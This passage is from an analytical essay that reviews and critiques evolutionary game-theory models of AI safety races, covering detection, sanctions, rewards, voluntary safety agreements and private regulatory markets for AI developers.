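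More developers widen the reversed dilemma. Without detection, it runs from c/b to N × c/b, where N is the number of developers. With b at 6 and c at 1, that is 0.17 to 0.33 for two developers and 0.17 to 0.83 for five. The upper end rises because the market stays the same size while each additional developer pays for its own precautions. With b at 4, four safe developers would earn nothing at all. (The lower end comes from Conditionally Safe, and so depends on the doubtful convention.)

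### The advice to monitor less

Han and colleagues conclude that in the dilemma zone of a long race, policy should promote unsafe development, and that less monitoring would raise welfare. Cimpeanu and colleagues repeat that this zone needs more innovation instead of more compliance. In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, the researchers called long races "AI marathons" and wrote that regulating them looked like stifling over-regulation.

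Their own welfare curves suggest that the stakes are usually small. Han and colleagues plot the average payoff against the detection probability for four levels of risk, each with its own vertical scale:

| Setback probability | Range marked on the welfare axis | What more detection does to welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 to 1.6 | lowers it |
| 0.4 | 1.005 to 1.030 | lowers it |
| 0.7 | 1.001 to 1.005 | raises it, then lowers it |
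| 0.9 | 1.0047 to 1.0050 | raises it, then lowers it |

Detection has a large effect only when the setback probability is 0.1, although the curves all look equally dramatic. At that probability, two unsafe developers receive an average payoff of 1.8 each without inspections, compared with 1 for safe developers, and detection removes most of that advantage. At 0.4, ending detection altogether raises developers' average payoff by about 2.5%. The increase would be 20% if all of them worked unsafely, but in this model most stay safe even without inspections, so a government would have to encourage risk-taking directly to achieve the rest of that gain.

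At 0.7 and 0.9 the population is safe nearly all the time, whatever the inspectors do. Han and colleagues correctly report that an intermediate level of monitoring is best in these races, but at 0.9 the whole marked range is 0.03% of the payoff. The slight fall at high detection rates seems to come from retaliation again. When detection is certain, Conditionally Safe developers that have responded to an unsafe rival by working unsafely also lose all their income, which makes their strategy a little easier to displace.

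### Longer penalties and shared risk

A penalty that lasts for several rounds is useless in a short race but powerful in a long one. Han and colleagues find that even rare detection leads to the same outcome as detection in every round, if a caught developer loses its market income for a significant part of the race. Suppose inspectors catch unsafe work 10% of the time. If a caught developer loses only that round's income, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.16 per round before allowing for setbacks. If it also loses its income for the next 99 rounds, it earns 0.22 per round, according to the formula in the appendix.

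A regulator could therefore replace frequent inspections with long exclusions from the market. Whether that helps depends on the aim, because long exclusions make developers work safely at any setback probability, including the low ones at which safety is a loss in the same model.

Sharing the risk has the opposite effect, making caution less attractive. Han and colleagues again let a disaster at an unsafe developer take a fraction γ of its rival's payoff. This matters more in a long race than in a short one because the rival has a steady income to lose. Without detection, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 raises the threshold for Always Safe from 0.64 to 0.74 and for Conditionally Safe from 0.25 to 0.5, because a careful developer now bears part of the danger its rival creates while still paying for its own precautions.

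Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because more developers take risks in the range where risk-taking benefits them more than safety, and they conclude that shared risk reduces the need for regulation. As in short races, that conclusion depends on leaving out the harm two unsafe developers could do to each other. If a disaster at either one ruined both, and their disasters were independent, safety would be better for developers above a setback probability of about 0.29 instead of 0.5. Much of the extra risk-taking would then leave developers worse off.

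### Who gains when an unsafe product is withdrawn

A deeper problem with the advice to monitor less is how the model counts a successful inspection. If inspectors catch one of two unsafe developers, the other takes the whole market, and their combined income doesn't change. If inspectors catch both, neither sells anything that round, and welfare falls by the full value of the market. At a detection probability of 0.6, both are caught in 36% of the rounds between two unsafe developers. The calculation leaves out any benefit to customers who are spared an unsafe product. Detection doesn't reduce the chance of a setback either, because an Always Unsafe developer skips precautions again in the next round.

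Under these rules, detection can raise welfare only by pushing developers toward safe work when safe work already earns them more, and it cannot protect anyone. The finding that monitoring lowers welfare in low-risk races is therefore close to an assumption of the model. Han and colleagues concede in their 2026 review that existing race models are incomplete because they neglect the social context of AI development, including how users behave.

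Detecting unsafe work can be a benefit in a model that includes users. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), journalists investigate AI creators and report what they find. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose a larger amount from adopting an unsafe one, while the creator profits either way. When an accurate warning stops users from adopting an unsafe product, the creator loses the profit, but the users avoid that larger loss.

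It doesn't take much harm to customers to overturn the advice. In the long race with no detection, each of two unsafe developers sells 2 worth of products per round. At a setback probability of 0.4, each developer gains 0.2 more when both work unsafely than when both work safely. Customers lose more than developers gain if unsafe products are worth over 0.2 less to them than safe ones, which is 10% of what they pay. At a setback probability of 0.1, where the developers' gain is largest, that threshold is 40%. These calculations are not in the papers, and they leave out harm to people who never bought the product. Including that harm would lower both thresholds.

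*Both eyes open* (2023), a later paper, models private regulators paid by a government. It also weighs risk reduction against over-regulation, and recommends that the payments not be too generous. The exception is when unsafe AI does large harm to outsiders, in which case reducing the risk comes first.

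## Sanctions and rewards that change a developer's speed

Detection fails in a short race because an unsafe developer that is caught still finishes first and takes the prize. In their 2021 paper on incentives, Han and colleagues therefore tested punishments and rewards that change a developer's speed. Punishments usually reduce unsafe development more than rewards do, but the most effective punishments also suppress unsafe development in races where developers would earn more by taking the risk.

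### How developers punish and reward each other

The paper adds two strategies to Always Safe and Always Unsafe, a punisher and a rewarder, which both work safely in every round. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, the punisher lowers the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. If the rival was safe, the rewarder raises the rival's speed by s_β and lowers its own by s_α. These changes do not accumulate from round to round. A speed of zero means no progress, and a negative speed means the punishment destroys work already done.

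The model uses the same two numbers, s_α and s_β, to represent reporting a rival's misconduct, refusing to collaborate with it and lending it staff. It also assumes that developers always know whether their rival was safe, which is a strong assumption, especially for press reports. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, coverage fails to make developers safer if it is unreliable or if users find it too burdensome to follow.

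### Punishment that costs as much as it inflicts

Suppose punishment costs both developers the same amount of speed, so s_β equals s_α. The unsafe developer is still faster than the punisher by s − 1 and still wins. But it now wins later. It covers s in the first round, before the punishment begins, and the remaining W − s at the reduced speed s − s_α. The race therefore lasts

r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α) rounds.

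With W = 100 and s = 1.5, a punishment of 0.75 lengthens the race from 67 rounds to 132. The winner's prize of 10,000 then averages 76 per round instead of 150.

The risk-dominance test shows when this delay is enough. A punisher gets B/(2W) per round against another punisher and no prize against an unsafe rival. An unsafe developer that avoids a setback gets B/r against a punisher and sB/(2W) against another unsafe developer. Leaving out the small market terms, punishers resist unsafe developers when

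B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × (B/r + sB/(2W)), which means p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

| Speed each developer loses | Rounds in the race | Punishers resist unsafe work above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 132 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 329 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | never ends | 0.33 |

(The paper states that a smaller r makes the condition easier to meet, but its formula implies the opposite.)

In the last row neither developer makes any progress, and the punisher's precautions still reduce its payoff. Since neither wins anything from the other, the test compares a population of safe developers with a population of unsafe ones. Welfare depends on the same comparison, so the threshold falls exactly on the lower edge of the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues conclude that a punisher should slow its rival as much as possible, even if it slows itself just as much. They point out that in ordinary cooperation games,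 punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts its target much more than the punisher.

These thresholds assume that developers care about income per round. If they care about total income from one race instead, an unsafe winner collects the same 10,000 however long the race takes, and a punishment of equal cost has no effect unless it stops the race.

The test also compares only two strategies, so it doesn't show how hard it is for punishers to spread. With a setback probability of 0.6, a punishment of 1.2 and β at 0.01 (the value in the 2021 paper), a lone punisher in an unsafe population loses about 1 per round while the others earn 31, and its strategy takes over roughly once in 45,000 attempts. Punishers pass the test only because a lone unsafe player takes over a population of punishers even less often.

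Unsafe developers can return more easily. When everyone is safe, nobody punishes anyone, so Always Safe earns as much as the punishers and can replace them by chance. An unsafe newcomer then faces no punishment, and its strategy takes over about 11% of the time. Han and colleagues describe this as a cycle from Always Safe to Always Unsafe to punishers and back. With these payoffs, the population spends over 99% of its time in the unsafe stage.

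### Cheap, strong punishment

Punishment works much better if it changes who wins. If it slows the punisher by 0.3 and its unsafe rival by 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher then overtakes its rival, finishes after about 142 rounds and collects the whole prize. It averages about 72 per round, compared with 51 against a safe rival, where the two would split the prize. At a setback probability of 0.6, a lone punisher among unsafe developers earns more than twice as much as they do, and its strategy spreads easily.

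The punisher overtakes its rival when s_β exceeds s_α by more than about s − 1, which is 0.5 here. This condition doesn't depend on how much developers value finishing early. It also hardly depends on the setback probability, which leads to over-regulation. At a setback probability of 0.2, unsafe developers earn about 62 each, but a lone punisher earns 72, so punishers take over and everyone then earns 51.

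Han and colleagues report the same pattern in their paper on voluntary commitments. Punishment that slows the punisher by 0.3 and the punished developer by 1 suppresses unsafe development in much of the innovation zone. If it slows both by 1, a lot of unsafe development remains in the dilemma zone. They propose punishing only developers that have broken a safety agreement.

A developer that can win the whole prize by punishing a rival also has reasons to punish that are unrelated to safety. Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers may interfere with competitors for selfish reasons, for instance through cyberattacks, but their model only lets safe developers punish unsafe ones.

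A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it can be to separate safety motives from competitive ones. Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that it had limited the model's usefulness for building frontier language models, Willison (2026) reported. Anthropic cited recent models' ability to speed up their own development. The limits applied to a type of request, whether or not the developer making it was careful, and users could not see when they took effect. Fortune (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use the model for such work. Anthropic soon apologized and promised to make the limits visible, according to Willison (2026), but it did not drop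 them.

When only two developers are racing, one can cut the other off by refusing to collaborate. In a larger field, the rival can look for help elsewhere, so the other developers would have to refuse together. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a legal analysis, notes that American law usually treats boycotts agreed among competitors as illegal whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that courts may not accept safety as a defence for restricting competition. The punishments easiest to carry out lawfully are therefore those a developer imposes alone, which may have little effect on a rival with other partners.

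### Why rewarders stay rare but still help

A rewarder does nothing for an unsafe rival and loses the prize to it, just as Always Safe does. Two rewarders help each other, so each moves at 1 + s_β − s_α. Comparing their share of the prize with what an unsafe developer earns gives the condition for rewarders to resist unsafe work:

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

If giving a reward slows the giver by as much as it speeds up the recipient, the threshold stays at its original value of 1 − 1/(3s). Rewards therefore make a difference only when the recipient's gain in speed, s_β, is larger than the giver's loss, s_α. With s_α = 1.5, s_β = 3 and s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

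Rewarders cannot keep this advantage. In the example, two rewarders each move at 2.5 and earn 126 per round. But an Always Safe developer accepts a rewarder's help and gives none. It moves at 4, takes the whole prize and earns 401, while the rewarder earns 1. Always Safe therefore replaces rewarders almost as soon as it appears among them.

Rewarders make it easier for a population to stop being unsafe. At a setback probability of 0.75, Always Safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only once they number about 60 in a population of 100. Rewarders need only about 19, because they gain so much from meeting each other. After rewarders displace the unsafe developers, Always Safe developers displace them, leaving a safe population with hardly any rewarders. Any punishers present also accept help without returning it, so Han and colleagues expect punishment to prevail over rewards when developers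 are left to enforce safety themselves.

The example assumes that help is extremely productive. Two rewarders take every precaution and still move faster than unsafe developers, whose speed is 1.5. They also earn 126 per round, more than the 77 that two unsafe developers would earn with no risk of a setback. If developers could help each other this much, unsafe development would not be the best outcome even in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues still count the survival of unsafe development there as a success for rewards, because they define the zones by what developers could earn without helping each other.

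OpenAI promised a reward of this kind in its 2018 charter, which committed the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the company's new principles do not mention stepping aside.

Companies do share some safety knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement among its members to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members give up much less by sharing this information than they would by giving up a lead, and every member can benefit, however carefully it worked in the previous round. The sharing also serves commercial ends. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026)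 reports that the three companies used the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that were extracting results from their models. Even this sort of exchange attracts legal scrutiny. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division said his team discussed information-sharing among AI companies every day.

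### Punishment and rewards compared

The table shows how often the whole population is unsafe when Always Safe, Always Unsafe and either punishers or rewarders compete. The percentages are calculated from the payoffs in the 2021 paper, with s = 1.5, no detection and β = 0.01, but do not appear in the paper. A setback probability of 0.2 is in the innovation zone, and the other two probabilities are in the dilemma zone.

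| Measure | Own speed lost | Change in rival's speed | Unsafe at 0.2 | Unsafe at 0.6 | Unsafe at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | about 100% | about 100% | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.3 | −1 | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| Reward | 0.3 | +1 | about 100% | about 100% | 46% |
| Punishment | 1 | −1 | about 100% | about 100% | 49% |
| Punishment | 1.5 | −3 | about 100% | about 100% | 31% |
| Reward | 1.5 | +3 | about 100% | about 100% | 20% |

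Punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little is the only measure here that has much effect at 0.6, and the only one that causes over-regulation at 0.2. Rewards do better than punishment when both greatly slow the developer using them but change the rival's speed by much more, as in the last two rows. Han and colleagues found the same exception. In the compliance zone, neither measure changes the outcome, because developers end up safe anyway.

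Rewards cause no over-regulation, but in this table they have almost no effect in most of the dilemma zone. A lone rewarder among unsafe developers has nobody to reward and earns almost nothing. Unsafe payoffs are low enough for a few rewarders to become established only when the setback probability is close to the upper threshold.

### Should a regulator reward first and punish later?

Han and colleagues advise policymakers to prefer rewards while a technology's risk is unknown, because a mistaken punishment can suppress low-risk innovation and a mistaken reward does not. They advise considering strong sanctions once policymakers know the risk is high. In support of rewards, they cite the history of public rewards for innovation in Britain and proposals for Covid-19 vaccines. They name aircraft and medical products as candidates for sanctions.

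This advice considers only one of the two possible mistakes. When the setback probability is 0.2, cheap, strong punishment lowers each developer's payoff by about 10 per round. But when it is 0.6, relying on rewards leaves developers unsafe, and each earns about 20 less than if all were safe. Suppose again that a regulator considers every setback probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Cheap, strong punishment then raises the average payoff by about 3 per round, while the large reward in the last row of the table raises it by less than 2. So at this speed advantage, punishment is the better choice under uncertainty even when only developers' income counts. A larger speed advantage could reverse that, because it widens the innovation zone and makes unsafe rivals harder to overtake.

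Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for punishment because it narrows the range of risk levels at which enforcing safety is a mistake. The advice to start with rewards is therefore most convincing for technologies whose failures would mainly hurt their developers. When a technology might do great public harm and its risk is unknown, there is reason to worry about a measure that allows unsafe development to continue.

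The researchers later became less confident in both sanctions and rewards. Han and colleagues wrote in their summary of the regulation dilemma that incentives are much harder to set correctly in an AI race than in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is always the behaviour to encourage. Han (2022) concluded in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that neither simple sanctions nor simple rewards could fully solve the problem while data on risk were scarce.

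Aircraft and medical products also fit the model poorly. If a setback were nearly certain to ruin a careless manufacturer, the race would be in the compliance zone, and manufacturers would take precautions without sanctions. Governments police these industries largely because passengers and patients bear much of the harm, and the developers' payoffs in the model don't include that harm.

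## Voluntary safety agreements and those who break them

A regulator that punishes all unsafe work needs to know which zone a race is in. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by letting developers decide whether a safety rule applies to them. Before a race starts, two developers may agree to work safely in every round. A developer that signs and then works unsafely faces punishment, while one that openly refuses to sign can work unsafely without penalty.

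Han and colleagues base their proposal on soft law, meaning codes of conduct, professional guidelines and other standards that governments cannot directly enforce. They keep commitments voluntary but add a sanction for anyone who breaks one.

### The five strategies

An agreement exists only if both developers offer to sign. Han and colleagues give the strategies short labels, shown here in brackets:

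| Strategy | Offers to sign? | Under an agreement | Without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe signer (AS-in) | yes | safe | unsafe |
| Punisher (PS) | yes | safe, and slows down a cheat | unsafe |
| Cheat (AU-in) | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| Safe refuser (AS-out) | no | – | safe |
| Open refuser (AU-out) | no | – | unsafe |

Safe signers and punishers differ only when they meet a cheat. Punishers lose some of their own speed when they punish, so safe signers benefit from a deterrent they do nothing to maintain. In a second version of the model, an outside institution does the punishing, and the punisher strategy disappears.

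Han and colleagues also include a cost per round for offering to sign, but they don't give its value in the settings listed for their figures. It is zero in the calculations below except where noted.

### What happens when they meet

In the usual short race, with W = 100, B = 10,000, s = 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.6, two punishers sign, work safely and earn 51 each per round. The same is true of two safe signers, or of a punisher paired with a safe signer.

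When a punisher meets an open refuser, there is no agreement, so both work unsafely from the first round. They tie and earn 30.8 each. An Always Safe developer in the punisher's place would have earned 0.6, and the refuser would have earned 61.

A cheat that meets a safe signer earns that 61, because the signer keeps its promise and does nothing about the breach. When two cheats meet, both sign and then work unsafely, and neither complains, so they earn 30.8 each.

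When a cheat meets a punisher, the result depends on how much punishing slows the punisher. Han and colleagues mainly examine a punishment that slows the cheat by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, starting in the second round. If it slows the punisher by only 0.3, the punisher again wins and averages 72 per round, while the cheat gets less than 2. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops moving but still takes precautions, so it loses 1 per round. The cheat then finishes after 198 rounds and averages about 22 per round.

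### Which strategies prevail

With strong selection (β = 1), Han and colleagues find the same pattern at both costs of punishment. Open refusers prevail in the innovation zone, punishers in the first part of the dilemma zone, and safe refusers in the rest of that zone and in the compliance zone. They report similar results with β at 0.1 and 10.

The success of safe refusers is hard to reconcile with the strategies as described. Signers work unsafely against anyone who doesn't sign, so a lone safe refuser among punishers loses every race and earns 0.6, while the punishers earn 51. Based on the payoffs above, punishers and safe signers should prevail instead when risk is high. Developers work safely in either case, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

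The next table compares agreements to punishment of all unsafe work. It shows how often the whole population is unsafe. The percentages are not in the paper, but are calculated from the same payoffs with β set to 1.

| Who punishes whom | Unsafe at a setback probability of 0.2 | Unsafe at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | about 100% | about 100% |
| Rivals punish all unsafe work, at a cost of 0.3 | 1% | 1% |
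| Rivals punish only cheats, at a cost of 0.3 | 99% | 1% |
| Rivals punish all unsafe work, at a cost of 1 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Rivals punish only cheats, at a cost of 1 | about 100% | 67% |
| An institution punishes all unsafe work | about 0% | about 0% |
| An institution punishes only cheats | about 100% | about 0% |

When punishment takes little to carry out, punishing all unsafe work makes developers work safely in both races, which is over-regulation in the race with a setback probability of 0.2. Under the same condition, punishing only developers who break a safety agreement gives a higher payoff in both races, and the regulator doesn't need to know the setback probability.

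### Why refusing doesn't pay in the dilemma zone

An open refuser never faces punishment, so something else must stop refusal from spreading. The risk-dominance test shows what it is. Write v for B/(2W) again and leave out the small market terms. A punisher gets v against another punisher and (1 − p_r) × sv against an open refuser, since both are then unsafe. The refuser gets (1 − p_r) × sv against either. Punishers therefore prevail over refusers when

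v > (1 − p_r) × sv, which means p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the lower edge of the dilemma zone for any speed advantage. A developer who refuses the agreement always gets the same payoff as one in an unsafe pair, so refusing is better only if two unsafe developers get higher payoffs than two safe ones.

Signers also spread easily. A lone punisher among open refusers earns the same as they do, and once there are two punishers, they gain when they meet each other. At a setback probability of 0.6, a lone punisher's strategy takes over a population of refusers about 26% of the time, whereas a lone Always Safe developer had almost no chance of taking over an unsafe population. Agreements should therefore also help in the compliance zone, where safety can be slow to get started.

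A developer that refuses to sign loses its advantage because the signers threaten to work unsafely too. Conditionally Safe developers in the original model made a similar threat, but it failed because they discovered an unsafe rival only after the first round, when it was already ahead. With an agreement, signers can identify an unsafe rival before the race begins, because it refuses to sign. Han and colleagues also note that the commitment stage lets safe developers identify those who don't want to commit.

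The agreement fails unless punishers threaten to act unsafely against refusers. If punishers stayed safe, a refuser would take the whole prize from them, and the threshold would return to 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. At a setback probability of 0.6, the population would be unsafe about 99% of the time, even if punishers lost little by punishing cheats.

In an appendix, Han and colleagues test an alternative version and find similar levels of safety. The captions say this version makes AU-in always safe, apparently a slip for AS-in, the safe signer. Punishers still work unsafely when there is no agreement, which Han and colleagues give as the reason punishers prevail over open refusers. The appendix therefore shows only that safe signers can drop the threat to work unsafely without an agreement as long as punishers keep it.

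The threat to be unsafe if a rival refuses the agreement is believable under the model's payoffs, because a developer facing an unsafe rival earns 30.8 by being unsafe and 0.6 by being safe. But a developer that wanted an agreement because it feared harming the public might not want to double the danger when a rival refuses. A rival that expects the developer to stay safe can expect to earn 61 by refusing.

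### When cheats survive

The 67% in the table comes from a cycle. As with punishment of all unsafe work, safe developers who don't punish can replace punishers by chance while there is nobody to punish. Cheats then replace the safe signers. If punishment costs 1, a lone punisher among cheats loses money, so cheats remain until open refusers replace them by chance. Signers then replace the refusers, and the cycle starts again. Cheats dominate the population about 65% of the time, and punishers dominate for most of the rest.

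Han and colleagues acknowledge that cheats may survive if punishment is inefficient, and suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one remedy. When the probability of a setback is above about two thirds, cheating stops being a problem because even an unpunished cheat earns less than the safe signers.

Surprisingly, a small cost of signing makes the population safer. Cheats and open refusers do the same work, but only cheats bear the cost of signing. When that cost is 0.1 per round, a tenth of the cost of precautions, refusers replace cheats much sooner, and signers who comply then replace the refusers. The population is unsafe about 20% of the time instead of 67%. If the original calculations included a signing cost, that might explain why Han and colleagues found that punishers prevailed even when punishment had a high cost.

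In the model, agreements achieve almost nothing if nobody punishes those who break them. At a setback probability of 0.6, for example, developers would behave unsafely 99% of the time. Han and colleagues call sanctions essential.

### Leaving enforcement to an institution

An institution that punishes violators removes the weak point in the cycle, because safe signers no longer depend on other developers to do it. Imposing these sanctions also costs developers nothing in the model, and Han and colleagues leave the institution's own costs to future work.

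They test sanctions that slow a cheat by 1 and by 0.5, and report weaker results in the dilemma zone for the 0.5 sanction. The cheat's half-step lead from the first round may explain much of the difference. If the sanction starts in the second round, as it does when rivals punish, a cheat slowed by 0.5 moves at the same speed as its safe rival and still wins by half a step. Cheating is then the better strategy whenever the setback probability is below about 0.51.

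The model also assumes that the institution notices every breach, but it could miss some and still deter cheating. Suppose it either catches a cheat at once and slows it by 1, or never catches it. At a setback probability of 0.6, catching 18% of cheats is enough to remove the advantage of cheating. At 0.4 it must catch 45%, and at the lower edge of the dilemma zone about half.

Timing matters more. A cheat that goes unnoticed for 50 rounds has covered 75 steps while its rival has covered 50. Even if the institution then slows the cheat to a speed of 0.5, the two will tie, and if the institution acts any later, the cheat will win. An inspection near the end of the race would come too late unless the institution could also take away the prize.

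Han and colleagues think ordinary contracts could support these agreements. In their view, the windfall clause, a proposal that developers promise in advance to share an enormous prize with society, would need substantial new legal machinery. A contract between competitors to work more slowly would still raise the antitrust questions that Felstead examined. Because the developers may be in different countries, Han and colleagues expect an international body to enforce the agreements, which would then face the difficulties of treaties between states.

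### Do agreements work in every short race?

Han, Santos and colleagues conclude in *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short summary of this research, that voluntary commitments with sanctions are beneficial "in all scenarios that can be envisaged in the short-term race". This is close to right for two developers if punishment is effective and only their own income counts. The result doesn't depend on measuring success per round. If developers cared about their total income from one race, the agreement would spread at almost any level of risk.

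But developers sign only when it serves their joint interest. By the earlier calculation for short races, if one setback harms outsiders as much as the prize is worth, safety is better overall when the probability of a setback is above 0.11. However, signers prevail over refusers only when it is above 0.33. Between these two values, developers openly refuse to sign, work unsafely and impose the harm on other people, which counts as a success in the model because it avoids over-regulation. A voluntary agreement cannot correct this, since the people harmed have no say in whether anyone signs, but a rule that applied to everyone could.

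The other large restriction is that Han and colleagues study only agreements between pairs of developers. They leave larger groups to future work, though they expect the same qualitative conclusions. Whether those conclusions hold for larger groups depends on how many developers must sign.

If five developers race and the agreement takes effect only when all of them sign, one refusal voids the agreement and makes everyone unsafe. A refuser therefore again does no better than an unsafe population, and the threshold stays at 1 − 1/s. But the agreement spreads much more slowly, because signers benefit only in races where all five have signed. At a setback probability of 0.6, a lone signer's strategy takes over a population of open refusers about 3% of the time, compared with 26% when developers race in pairs.

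If four signatures are enough for an agreement to take effect and the signers then work safely, the fifth developer can refuse to sign and take the whole prize. At this risk, it averages 60 per round from the prize, compared with 20 if all five developers work safely and share the prize equally. Requiring fewer signatures makes an agreement easier to reach but also makes refusal more profitable.

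### Later work on agreements in groups

Researchers have studied this choice of threshold, though in games without a prize for finishing first. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulate 10,000 players on a grid who interact with their neighbours in groups of five. Each player can contribute to a common pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally among the group, including those who contributed nothing. Players can first commit to contributing, but the commitment takes effect only if enough of them join.

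When an institution fines players who commit and then don't contribute, contributions are highest when the agreement requires four or all five group members to join. Players who intend to cheat then commit too, so they get fined. At low thresholds, free riders do better by never committing, so fines rarely apply. Weak fines work best at intermediate thresholds. Rewards for keeping the commitment produce frequent contributions at every threshold.

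At high thresholds, cooperation depends on players who commit, contribute if the commitment takes effect and contribute nothing if it fails. The same conditional behaviour makes refusal unattractive in the race. But a holdout in Flores and Han's game saves its own contribution and cannot take the whole pool, so the group can tolerate a holdout more easily than racing developers can.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models AI ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. Following the guidelines takes a share c of a group member's resources. If too few members follow them, there is a probability r that everyone loses a share m of what they have. A single member's decision changes the outcome only when the group is exactly one short of the required number, and that member then does better by following the guidelines if r × m is greater than c. LaCroix and Mohseni find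 that cooperation is most likely in small groups, when c is low, and when members think failure is likely to hurt them. They assume that anyone who promises to cooperate does so, so their model leaves out those who break their promises, who cause most of the trouble in the race.

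## Regulators and users who respond to incentives

In the previous models, the institution that enforces safety agreements has no costs and punishes every breach. Real enforcers need skilled staff and expensive tests, and some would gain by not spending the money. Later papers add regulators, and sometimes users and journalists, who copy the most successful strategy in their own group. In these models, a sound rule can fail because nobody gains by enforcing it.

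### Private regulators with a government client

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one to show that they met the targets. Competition among the regulators might produce better tests than a government agency would. In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han added such regulators to the short race.

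Their model has 50 regulators and 50 companies. A regulator is either thorough or lax. A thorough regulator earns 1 less in profit for each company it oversees, and in the main example it catches unsafe work with a probability of 0.6. A lax regulator catches nothing. A company that gets caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe one, so getting caught puts the prize at risk, which it did not in the original model. Companies see whether their regulator is thorough before they decide how to work. They can be always safe, always unsafe or conditional, meaning safe only under a thorough regulator.

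The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under a bounty, it pays them only for the unsafe companies they catch. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it pays them for every company, but takes the money back if they miss unsafe work that they should have caught. A regulator that oversees two unsafe companies must catch both to keep the payment, which a thorough one manages 36% of the time. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

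| Companies are | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bova and colleagues find that under the bounty no regulator invests in good tests, and companies behave as if there were no regulators. But a bounty of 1.2 could hardly have worked, because even when every company is unsafe, a thorough regulator expects to collect only 0.72, less than its extra cost of 1.

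### Why a larger bounty fails too

If the bounty is 3 instead, a thorough regulator earns 0.8 when companies are unsafe, so more regulators become thorough. Companies respond by becoming safe or conditional, and the bounties stop. Regulators then save money by becoming lax, and the conditional companies go back to being unsafe.

The bounty does not revive thorough regulation at this point, even though there is plenty of unsafe work to catch. When a regulator becomes thorough, the companies it oversees see the change and start working safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1, despite having done exactly what the public would want. The market stays in this state until companies happen to drift from conditional to always unsafe, which makes no difference to them while all regulators are lax.

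An example using the paper's payoffs shows the size of this trap. Suppose the setback probability is 0.6, the speed advantage is 1.5, and regulators respond strongly to profit (β = 1 for regulators and 0.02 for companies, whose payoffs are much larger). Companies are then safe only about 6% of the time under a bounty of 3, but about 60% of the time under a smaller vigilant payment of 1.2.

Vigilant payments work better because they reward deterrence. When companies are conditional, a thorough regulator keeps its payment and a lax one loses it. If lax regulators catch unsafe work with probability p_l, being thorough pays when

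g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²),

where g is the payment and r_l − r_h is the profit a regulator gives up by being thorough. In the example, g must exceed 1.

The remaining 40% comes from complacency. While all regulators are thorough, conditional companies can drift into being always safe. A lax regulator then has no unsafe work to miss and earns 1.2 instead of 0.2, so regulators become lax and unsafe work returns.

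The contrast between the two payments depends on regulators noticing small differences in profit. Bova and colleagues list a β of 0.02 for both populations. At that value, regulators would copy each other almost at random, and companies would be safe about 45% of the time under the vigilant payment and 30% under a bounty of the same size. The paper's figures show a much larger difference.

### How much to pay, and who checks the regulators

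Bova and colleagues averaged welfare over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and all setback probabilities. Average welfare jumps once the payment exceeds 1, but falls again if the payment is too high. Above about 2.8, regulators earn more by being thorough even when companies stay unsafe, so they also punish risk-taking that benefits the companies. A detection probability of about 0.6 works best, because companies then become safe at roughly the level of risk where safety starts to give them a higher payoff. A much higher probability would also deter unsafe work in the innovation zone.

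In the model, a government agency that is always thorough removes the dilemma zone entirely but causes far more over-regulation than a market of private regulators. Private regulators avoid this extra over-regulation because they give up where they can't deter companies and the government won't pay them. That is an advantage only if unsafe work does little harm to outsiders.

The same objection applies to the paper's language model example. Bova and colleagues suppose a risk of disaster around 50% and a speed advantage around 4, and conclude that a regulatory market would mostly over-regulate such models. But the disaster here is mass misinformation, which mainly harms people outside the companies. Elsewhere they find that harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefits of early AI makes the market much more valuable.

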